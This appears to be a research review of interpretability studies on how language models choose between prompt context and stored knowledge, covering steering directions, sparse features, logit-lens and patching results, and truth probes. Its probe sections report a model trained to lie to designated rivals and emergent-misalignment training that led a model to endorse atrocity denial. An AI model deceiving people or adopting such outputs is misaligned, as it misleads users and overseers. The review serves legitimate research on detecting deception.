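The method also found effective directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. Each model family has its own direction and scale. For Gemma, a value of 150 steers the model toward the context and −100 steers it toward stored knowledge. For Mistral, the corresponding values are −5 and 5. In both families, a direction learned on the fine-tuned model also worked in the untuned instruct and base versions.

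To test whether models use the direction without steering, Minder and colleagues measured the value along u while different versions of Llama read the written instructions. The gap between the values for the two instructions was larger in versions that did better on the task, and its correlation with pair accuracy was 0.908. In Gemma and Mistral, the correlation was above 0.87. This is good evidence that capable models set the value themselves, although each correlation comes from a limited number of model versions.

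### When the model has to compute the answer

Minder and colleagues report that both fine-tuning and steering work better when the model can copy the answer from the prompt than when it has to calculate it. This main limit appears in a set of arithmetic problems. One prompt redefines 5 as 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2. The stored answer is 3, but the context answer is 5, which the model has to find by substituting the new value and calculating (9 + 1)/2. If the prompt instead stated that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, the model could copy the 7.

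This item is an imperfect test because the number 5 already appears in the prompt, so a model could answer correctly by repeating it. Redefining 5 as 7 would avoid the problem, since the answer would then be 4.

The fine-tuned model also did much worse on arithmetic when it received written instructions, so the difficulty isn't specific to steering. Steering matched or beat those instructions across the datasets tested. After the model selects a source, it still has to do the computation.

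"Follow the context" also can't mean setting aside all stored knowledge, because the model still needs to know how to add and divide. The Eiffel Tower question also requires some stored knowledge, and a value of 6 or −6 along u doesn't specify which stored facts to keep.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, studied a similar problem with images. They tested six models on 3,049 examples with counterfactual pictures, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They learned a direction in a fine-tuned version of each model and applied it to the original model. Average pair accuracy rose from 14.7% with written instructions to 37.7% with steering alone, while fine-tuning reached 52.7%. A random direction lowered it to 5.9%, so the gain depends on the direction used. The measure is lenient because the model only has to rank the right answer above the other candidate.

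Fine-tuning helped least on questions about number and weight, which require the model to infer the answer from the picture. In one example, a pencil and a basketball sit on a balance scale, and the model must use the scale's tilt to tell which is heavier.

### Trust in the context or obedience to an instruction

Minder and colleagues learned u from prompts that instruct the model to use or ignore the context, so u could represent either how far to rely on the context or the instruction itself. Steering without a written instruction doesn't show which, because it may imitate the effect of reading one. They leave open whether u also affects instruction-following in general.

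A direction learned without any instructions would help to separate the two explanations. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared questions asked alone with the same questions after a false passage. They kept only facts that the model answered correctly in several phrasings but got wrong after reading the passage. They then took the difference between the average activations at the last position:

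$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{question alone}} - \bar{h}_{\text{passage and question}}$$

Adding a positive multiple of the direction v makes the stored answer more likely, and adding a negative multiple makes the context answer more likely. This worked in all four models tested, so researchers can find such a direction without giving the model any instruction.

The comparison introduces a different ambiguity, because only one of the two prompts contains a passage. Adding v might make the model behave as though it had read nothing before the question. To check, Lou and colleagues also computed directions from passages that agreed with the stored answer and from irrelevant passages. These are their results on ParaConflict, the dataset that Li and colleagues had used to test JuICE:

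| Passages used to find the direction | Stored answers, steering toward memory | Context answers, steering toward the context |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.9% | 81.7% |
| Contradict stored knowledge | 86.5% | 96.5% |
| Agree with stored knowledge | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| Irrelevant | 74.0% | 83.2% |

Lou and colleagues conclude that the direction captures more than general sensitivity to context, because the contradictory passages gave the strongest effects. But irrelevant passages produced 58 of the 71 points gained when steering toward memory. Much of that effect may come from the model discounting any text before the question, whether or not it conflicts with its stored knowledge.

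The direction seems to have more to do with using supplied information than with obeying instructions. Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, which asks the model to answer from false retrieved passages. If the direction represented obedience, steering should also help on IFEval, which tests requirements such as length and format. Llama's score there rose only from 33.6% to 35.0%, and the largest gain in any model was 4.3 points.

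The paper is inconsistent about the steering on these tasks. According to the method section, negative multiples of the direction favour the context, but an appendix attributes corrected answers on the same tasks to positive multiples. Until this is resolved, the results are weak evidence about what the direction represents.

Steering also reduced accuracy on questions without a conflicting passage. The unsteered model had answered all of these questions correctly, but accuracy fell to between 81% and 98% with steering toward memory and to between 86% and 92% with steering toward the context. If the direction affected only the choice of source, these answers should not have changed.

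### Steering with sparse features

SpARE, a method from Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, changes many small components of the residual stream at once. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

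$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each direction f_i is a *feature*, and z_i measures how active it is. Most of the z_i are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept, which would let them change one concept without affecting others.

Zhao and colleagues collected prompts with false passages and split them by whether the model gave the context answer or the stored answer. They kept the features whose activity was most informative about which answer the model gave, measured by mutual information. They classed the features that were more active before context answers as context features and the rest as memory features.

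To steer the model toward memory, SpARE subtracts context features and adds memory features, within limits set by their typical values. If a context feature is at 2 but is typically at 5 when the model follows the context, SpARE subtracts only 2, because no more is present. If a memory feature is at 1 but is typically at 4, SpARE adds 3. It then scales the whole edit by a final factor.

In Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, steering toward memory raised the share of stored answers from 27% to 48%, and steering toward the context raised the share of context answers from 43% to 78%. Steering worked best in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues used layers 13 to 16 in this model, close to the layers that set the choice in Minder and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1.

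Both halves of the edit were necessary. When Zhao and colleagues only removed the unwanted features, the model gave neither answer, and when they only added the desired ones, it did worse than with no steering. They did not test multi-step questions or complex reasoning.

Later work found that SpARE changes many features it doesn't need to. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered the selected features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B. Some single features outperformed the whole set. Their method, KPI, records which features become more active when each of the others is strengthened, and keeps those that many others activate. In Gemma-2-9B, steering only eight features together was more effective than steering any one of them alone. Across models and datasets, KPI improved accuracy by 18% on average over the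 best method that steers many features. These tests cover only steering toward the context.

Steering one sparse feature amounts to adding one direction, so the KPI results partly support the idea that a single direction can control whether the model follows the prompt. They also suggest that more than one direction can do this, since several features in different layers each had a strong effect.

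Lou and colleagues compared the methods on NQ-Swap. The first number in each cell is how often the model gives the stored answer when steered toward memory, and the second is how often it gives the context's answer when steered toward the context.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7 / 49.4 | 46.5 / 36.7 | 32.8 / 52.6 | 42.2 / 45.8 |
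| Minder and colleagues | 53.5 / 52.3 | 50.8 / 46.1 | 58.6 / 60.7 | 52.1 / 54.6 |
| SpARE | 58.7 / 52.7 | 49.2 / 54.4 | 77.3 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 55.9 |
| Lou and colleagues | 56.8 / 55.5 | 54.6 / 56.0 | 80.9 / 65.4 | 59.0 / 60.2 |

The direction from Minder and colleagues moved the answers the intended way in all eight cases, but SpARE did better in seven. These figures aren't comparable with pair accuracy. A response that mentions both answers counts toward neither share here, which penalises a model for explaining that the passage is wrong.

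A method can steer a model well both toward the prompt and toward stored knowledge without finding the mechanism the model normally uses. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) adjusts a large model's output using smaller proxy models, without locating any direction inside the large one. In the same comparison, this method beat the direction from Minder and colleagues in seven of the eight cases. The layer patching and the correlation with task performance are therefore stronger evidence for an internal mechanism.

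Directions also work better on some new datasets than on others. Lou and colleagues learned a direction on NQ-Swap and used it to steer Llama toward memory. The share of stored answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. In *That's Deprecated!* (2025), steering based on question answering switched an 8-billion-parameter model between prompt and memory in only 12.6% of conflicts about programming code.

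### When both sources contribute

A single value along u can represent a preference for one source over the other, but not how much each contributes. The preference is the same whether both contribute strongly or both weakly. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that one direction is therefore not enough when the context and stored knowledge support the same answer, or when each supplies part of it.

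One study tracked two learned, perpendicular directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B, one for context and one for stored knowledge, while the models explained their answers in writing. When the two sources conflicted, activations near the final answer aligned more with the context direction. When the sources agreed, they aligned more with the stored-knowledge direction, as they also did in explanations containing invented claims.

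The scores behind these findings lose some of what the second direction adds. Islam and colleagues divide the size of each component by the sum of the two:

$$\alpha_{\text{context}} = \frac{|u_c^\top h|}{|u_c^\top h| + |u_p^\top h|}$$

Here u_c is the context direction and u_p is the stored-knowledge direction. The two shares always add up to 1, so each source gets half whether the components are both 3 or both 0.1.

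The Eiffel Tower question needs a strong contribution from both sources, but these shares would be the same if both contributions were weak. Even the original components would not show whether the contributing stored fact is the one the model needs or the one it has to override.

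## How the balance shifts from layer to layer

An answer that loses at the last layer may have been ahead at an earlier one. Researchers check this by reading the residual stream after every layer and comparing how strongly it supports the context answer and the stored one.

### Where the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues did this with the logit lens for all 31 of their models, using 500 prompts about capitals per condition. At the last position, they read the probability of the first token of each city. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the gap

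$$\Delta_\ell = \log P_\ell(\text{context answer}) - \log P_\ell(\text{stored answer})$$

If the lens gives London a probability of 2% and Warsaw 0.2%, the gap is ln 10, or about 2.3. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

The curves show when a preference becomes readable, but the model may form it in earlier layers. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, layers 12 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B determined whether the answer came from the context or from stored knowledge, well before the context answer emerged after layer 24. A gap near zero can mean that both answers are strong, that both are weak, or that prompts leaning in opposite directions cancel out.

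The losing answer can remain a candidate even when the gap is large. At a gap of 2.3, Warsaw is still a tenth as likely as London and could be the model's second choice.

### A correct answer that fades in the upper layers

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which the stored answer seems to lead in the middle layers and then lose. Each prompt gives eight labeled descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", followed by a ninth for the model to label. In the main condition, all eight examples are labeled "cat" and the ninth description fits a dog, so the model's knowledge of animals supports "dog" while the pattern in the prompt supports "cat". Liu counts an answer as correct if "dog" is more probable than "cat".

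| Model | Eight "cat" labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

Several models do poorly even with balanced labels, so a fall to 0% is a smaller drop for them than for Qwen3-8B. A version with four possible labels (dog, cat, bird and fish) gives firmer evidence, because three models scored at least 78% with balanced labels and 0% when all eight examples shared one wrong label.

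The effect depends on the number and position of the labels. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and never with eight "cat" labels. A single correct example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first.

Liu then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" ranked above "cat" in about 100% of cases, even when all eight labels were "cat". By layer 14, that figure was 0%. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer, which its upper layers then override.

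The lens result is weaker evidence for this account than it first appears. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell after the middle layers, from about 100% to 49%, so about half of the drop occurs without a shared label. Also, Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. If the middle layers favour "dog" over "cat" whatever the description, lens accuracy will be 100% even if the model has not identified the animal described.

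Liu argues that comparing the two conditions cancels out any bias in the lens. This supports the difference between the conditions, but the claim that the model has found the correct answer depends on the 100% score itself. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would help settle the question, because a fixed preference for "dog" would produce a score of 0% there. Liu tested the reverse case, with eight "dog" labels and a cat to identify, but reports only the models' final answers.

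### What patching adds

Liu's patching experiment doesn't depend on the lens. It used Pythia-1B, which also has 16 layers. Liu ran each test item with balanced labels and copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 at the last position into the run with eight "cat" labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

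$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{shared label}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{shared label}}}$$

Liu reports a recovery of 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%. Recovery calculated from the average probabilities is 97%. Liu may have calculated the ratio for each item and then averaged the ratios, which would explain the small difference.

Of the 560 possible sets of three layers, only one recovered more of the gap than layers 7, 10 and 11, and the average set recovered 18%. Copying MLP outputs had little effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, the influence of the labels was spread across more layers. Liu had to patch five layers to recover 89% of the gap, and no single layer recovered more than 6.7%.

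The labels therefore affect the answer at the last position, where a few attention heads retrieve them from the examples. But the copied activations came from a run that gave "dog" more support, so they may have supplied that support. Patching shows where the labels act, but not whether the model had already found the correct answer before that point.

### Do the results rule out a Bayesian account?

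Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense words. When all eight examples were labeled "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", these five words together received 42% to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%.

Liu considers this incompatible with Xie and colleagues' 2022 theory that models learn from examples by Bayesian inference. In that theory, a model weighs hypotheses about the task by how well they predict the examples, then answers based on those weights. Liu argues that varied nonsense fits no coherent task, so under this theory the model should remain uncertain and "dog" should become likely again. Liu also argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it.

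The result with eight identical labels is easy to explain in Bayesian terms, and Liu accepts that such labels are strong evidence for a task whose answer is always the same. Consider only the labels, and suppose a reasoner initially gives a probability of 1% to "the label is always cat" and 99% to "both labels are equally common". Eight "cat" labels in a row have a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/256 under the second. The probability that the label is always "cat" becomes

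$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times \frac{1}{256}} \approx 0.72$$

The reasoner now answers "cat". A single "dog" among the eight labels would show that the answer isn't always "cat", so the reasoner's answer would change sharply between seven and eight "cat" labels, much as Qwen3-8B's does.

The nonsense labels don't rule out Bayesian inference either, because a reasoner can include the hypothesis that labels are arbitrary codes. After eight nonsense labels, this hypothesis is far more likely than the one that labels name animals, so the reasoner should predict another code. Liu's argument works only if the model's hypotheses don't include this one.

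The argument from the middle layers has a different problem, which is that a Bayesian theory of this kind relates the prompt to the model's final probabilities but does not specify the order of the computation. A network could first compute what the description suggests and then add the evidence from the labels. Liu's results therefore count against a version of the theory with a narrow set of possible tasks, but not against every Bayesian account. Liu also writes that the paper does not contest theories at this level.

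### When context changes how words relate to each other

The logit lens tracks only candidate answers. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how a model represents words, to see whether a prompt can give familiar words new relations to one another.

In one experiment, researchers placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a random walk, which moves repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word, although the prompt never described the grid.

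To see how the model represented the words, Park and colleagues averaged each word's residual-stream vectors over its recent occurrences. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these averages differed most, and plotted the averages along them. With enough context, the 16 words formed a grid in layer 26.

The relations between words that the model had learned in training lasted longer in the early layers. In a second experiment, the researchers arranged words in a ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest. In layer 26, they were on opposite sides, as in the ring.

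#### The energy account

Park and colleagues measured the fit between the representations and the graph with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. It is the sum of squared distances between linked words:

$$E = \sum_{\text{linked pairs } (i,j)} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here h_i is the average vector for word i. Suppose the graph links "apple" to "car" and "car" to "bird", and the words lie on a line with "apple" at 0, "bird" at 1 and "car" at 4. The energy is then 4² + 3² = 25. Moving "car" to 1 and "bird" to 2 lowers it to 1² + 1² = 2.

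The energy would be zero if every word had the same vector, but the words stayed distinct in the plots and the measured energy never reached zero. Park and colleagues also proved that if the vectors minimise the energy without collapsing to a single vector, their first two principal components give a standard drawing of the graph, which explains why a grid would appear in the plot.

As the context grew, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues propose that the model implicitly minimises this energy. The falling energy is consistent with their proposal but does not show what process caused the fall. Linked words often appear next to each other in a random walk, so a model that only mixed some of the previous word into the current one would also bring their vectors closer together.

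The reorganisation is abrupt in a limited sense. Accuracy rises slowly at first and then more steeply, with a clear bend when plotted against the logarithm of context length. The bend comes later in larger grids. Park and colleagues checked whether the model might just be repeating neighbours it had already seen. With n words, the chance that a given word has appeared after l random draws is

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

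For 50 words and 50 draws, this is 64%. The curve lacks the bend seen in the model's accuracy, and requiring two appearances instead of one didn't produce it.

#### Weekdays keep their trained order

Most of the words in these experiments had no strong relation to one another, so little stored knowledge conflicted with the new structure. But models learn a strong order for the days of the week in training, and earlier research found that they represent the days as a ring. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days, placed them on a new ring and showed pairs of neighbours from it to the model.

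In layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the order learned in training, from Monday to Sunday, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The trained order therefore accounted for most of the variation between the days, but with enough context the model still did well at naming neighbours in the new ring.

This is good evidence that a stored structure can survive alongside one from the prompt. It also shows that the larger of the two need not determine the answer, because principal components rank directions by variation, not by their effect on the output. The energy account fits this case less well, because the new ring would have occupied the first two components if the model had fully minimised its energy.

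### How context changes a truth direction

When a model answers according to a false premise, it may represent the premise as true or still represent it as false. Researchers investigate this with *truth probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations for statements known to be true or false. Many of these probes use a single direction in the residual stream.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how a passage changes such a direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support a statement or refute it, with and without a passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activations that precede a false response from those that precede a true one, which gives a vector v. They then measured the angle between the two versions of v:

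$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{passage}} \cdot v_{\text{no passage}}}{\lVert v_{\text{passage}} \rVert\, \lVert v_{\text{no passage}} \rVert}\right)$$

In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle between them shrank to a minimum around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. It usually stayed level after that, but when the passage contradicted stored knowledge, it rose again in the later layers of three of the four models.

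Passages that contradicted stored knowledge also produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. The contradicting passages were longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51, but length can't explain the whole effect, because in Llama's last layer the contradicting passages turned the vector 18 to 22 degrees further than random text of the same length did.

However, the angle doesn't depend on which statements are true. Let r be the activations when the model is about to support a statement minus those when it is about to refute it. For a true statement, supporting it gives the true response, so v = r. For a false statement, refuting it gives the true response, so v = −r. The sign is the same with and without the passage, and reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged:

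$$(-r_{\text{passage}}) \cdot (-r_{\text{no passage}}) = r_{\text{passage}} \cdot r_{\text{no passage}}$$

Adarsh and colleagues would therefore get the same angles if they swapped every true and false label. They measured how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. A contradictory passage clearly affects this difference, but the result doesn't show that the passage changes how the model represents truth.

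### Do models represent a role's false beliefs as true?

Another approach is to train the probe on ordinary statements, then change the prompt without retraining it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, testing their probes on answers to exam questions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether the prompt gave five correct examples or two correct examples followed by three wrong ones. But the wrong examples concerned other questions, so they did not contradict the facts on which the probes were tested.

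Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, created a more direct conflict by having models play 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

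A system prompt alone made Llama-3.3-70B adopt a character's identity in every test. But prompts, examples and fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers barely changed how the model represented the truth of the character's beliefs. Two other kinds of training had larger effects. One, *Open Character Training*, teaches a model a character's voice and worldview in several stages. The other uses narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and causes *emergent misalignment*, in which the model behaves badly in general.

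To compare these methods, Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the probe so that false statements score 0 on average and true ones score 1. They also had the model assert a false belief, then either challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on that belief.

| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Shift toward "true" | Defends the belief | Reasons from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
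| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers different falsehoods, and its shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible. The figure for Open Character Training is uncertain because the paper gives 0.124 both as the overall shift and as the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30.

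Shallow role-play can change what a model says with little change in the probe's reading. The behavioural tests support this, because models with the lighter fine-tuning usually withdrew the false belief when challenged, often while staying in character. The two measures were also weakly correlated across individual statements (0.21). A counterfactual premise might likewise change an answer without changing how the model represents the underlying fact, but Sturgeon and colleagues tested characters, not premises.

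### What a truth probe may track instead

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and their scores give some reason to suspect this. The characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 after the lighter fine-tuning, but the training contributed only 0.05 of that. These statements scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before this training, perhaps because they sound plausible. Bao and colleagues suggest that truth probes partly capture what people widely believe.

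A probe may also track the answer the task requires. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer always match, so a probe trained only on those cases could be tracking either one.

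Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it always lied to rivals, then tested two probes on the same activations and scored them by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random case labeled 1 above a random case labeled 0, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Cases used to train the probe | AUROC with rivals |
|---|---|
| Allies only | 0.006 |
| Allies and rivals | 1.000 |

The first probe ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse. The second probe could still recover the true value, so the first probe's result doesn't mean that the value was hidden or lost. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the value from the prompt. Its success shows that the information was still available, but doesn't show whether the model treated it as true or used it.

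The same ambiguity affects research on false premises. The true answer to an ordinary question about Paris is also the answer the prompt requires, but the two differ when the prompt asks the model to assume that Paris is in Italy. A probe trained only on ordinary statements could be detecting either one, so its training data should include cases where the two differ.

### A preference for common words is not factual knowledge

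Besides stored facts, a model has another prior, a preference for words that are common in its training text. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that one direction in the output step of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models encodes word frequencies. They identified this direction by fitting it to the logarithms of token frequencies.

They split the final residual-stream vector into a part along this direction and a remainder. The model's probability for a word w then has the form

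$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \propto P_{\text{frequency}}(w)^{\lambda} \, L(w)$$

P_frequency(w) is how common the word is in general text, L(w) is the contribution of the remainder, and λ measures reliance on frequency. If one word is ten times as common as another, frequency favours it by a factor of 10 when λ = 1, by about 3.2 when λ = 0.5, and not at all when λ = 0.

Averaged over 200 Wikipedia passages, λ fell quickly as the model read more of each passage. Two controls show that this drop depends on useful information, not just length. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the words in each passage, λ stayed high. When they switched to a different article partway through, λ jumped and then fell again. Larger models generally had lower values, and Llama-3.1-70B reached negative ones, which means it suppressed common words.

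Multiplying λ by 0.65 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct removed 14.3% of the model's errors on a set of school mathematics problems, which would raise accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant in only two.

λ weights only the frequency term, so a fall in λ doesn't mean that a model is relying less on stored facts. After the statement that Poland's capital is London, the frequency term would favour London over Warsaw if "London" is the more common word, whatever the question. L(w) includes both the knowledge that Warsaw is the capital and the influence of the false statement, so both can remain strong when λ is zero.

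## How models apply a counterfactual rule learned from examples

A prompt can convey a false rule without stating it. If a prompt labels every favourable film review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", the model has to infer the reversal and apply it to a new review, overriding the ordinary meaning of the label words.

### Flipped labels and model size

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) gave models 32 examples of two-class tasks, such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and flipped a growing share of their labels. It scored the models' answers against the true labels. Guessing gives 50%, and a score well below that means the model is following the flipped labels.

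Even when every label was flipped, the accuracy of small models barely changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override label meanings emerges with scale. Their best evidence comes from PaLM, whose three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) differ only in size. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker because the size of text-davinci-002 is not public, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance. Lu and colleagues classed GPT-3 as a small model because its behavior resembled that of small models.

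Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell below chance. But it learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points at the smallest model size. Instruction tuning apparently improved learning from examples but increased reliance on word meanings even more.

*Symbol tuning* partly reverses this. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets whose labels had been replaced with arbitrary symbols, so the models could learn each task only from the examples. The training included no flipped labels, yet the models' accuracy in following flipped labels rose by 26.5 to 34 points, depending on their size. This brought them roughly back to the accuracy of PaLM before instruction tuning, but their average was still not significantly better than guessing.

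### Can small models follow flipped labels?

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) concludes that eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters do not learn to apply flipped labels from examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every test. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and since the two always differ, it would be zero for any model.

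The accuracy figures from the same study are more informative. This table covers film reviews with flipped labels, again scored against the true labels:

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
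| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight examples, the base Llama model gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time. On a second set of film reviews, Mistral-7B gave it 63% of the time. Accuracy was still falling at eight examples in all five models, whereas Lu and colleagues had used 32 examples. The prompts also asked the model to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, which reinforces the labels' ordinary meanings. Krishna Kumar's results therefore show that a few examples often fail to override label meanings in small models, but not that these models are incapable of following flipped labels.

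Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested even smaller models, with about 1 billion parameters, on up to 32 examples. Some were Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention as transformers do. All the models followed flipped labels better with examples than without. However, without examples, a model that knows the task scores near zero because its true answers count as errors, so the improvement could just be a rise to chance accuracy.

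Large models from 2026 often follow a false rule even when the prompt suggests that the rule doesn't apply. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,500 questions based on pseudoscientific theories. Each prompt describes a theory, gives several worked examples that follow it and then asks a new question. The wording suggests that the theory is, for instance, one person's private view, so the expected answer follows real science. Of six models, only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scientific answer more often than the theory's answer. Among the cases where a model gave one of those two answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scientific one 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

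The examples had more influence than the description. In Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share of real answers by an average of 30 percentage points, while removing the description raised it by 7.5. Whether following the theory is a mistake depends on how clearly the prompt indicates that the theory shouldn't be used. But the results leave little doubt that current models can use examples to override what they know. They also show a drawback of training models to do this, since symbol tuning and a similar method called MetaICL lowered the share of real answers by up to 15 percentage points.

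### Adding one to every sum

A label task has only a few possible answers, and all of them appear in the prompt. Altered arithmetic is harder because the model has to compute a new number. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer changed arithmetic rules from examples. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 19% correct without examples to 35% with 64 examples, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version stayed below 20%. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions, so the smaller model showed no measurable learning.

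*Off-by-one addition* is a simple rule of this kind, in which examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 imply that 3 + 3 = 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on numbers up to 999. All six models improved with more examples, and Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight. The test excluded prompts whose right answer appeared in an example, so copying could not explain these scores.

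To find the mechanism, Ye and colleagues used path patching on Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. They copied the output of one head at a time from a run with ordinary examples into a run with off-by-one examples. If F is the logit of the ordinary answer (6) minus that of the off-by-one answer (7), the effect of a patch is

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

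A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and −100% means that it fully restored the preference for 6. The strongest head, L39H7, had a value of −27%. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, Ye and colleagues repeated the procedure to find which earlier heads feed them. They propose that the circuit works in four steps:

1. In each example, early layers add the two numbers normally. At the equals sign in "1 + 1 =", the model is ready to predict 2.
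2. The next token is 3. At that position, eight *previous-token heads* attend back to the equals sign and record how the answer shown differs from the one the model had computed.
3. At the last equals sign, after "3 + 3", six *function induction heads* attend to the answers in the examples. They retrieve the recorded difference and add its effect, "one more", to the residual stream.
4. Four *consolidation heads* in the last two layers adjust the result.

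The middle two steps resemble an induction head and the earlier head that feeds it, except that the later heads carry over an operation instead of a token.

### Evidence that the model adds first and corrects later

With 16 examples, Gemma got 86% of the off-by-one problems right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs from the ordinary run, its accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Removing six random heads had little effect.

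Setting the heads to zero, or to their average over many ordinary problems, produced the same 0% and 100% as this replacement. The ordinary sum must therefore come from the rest of the network rather than from the other run.

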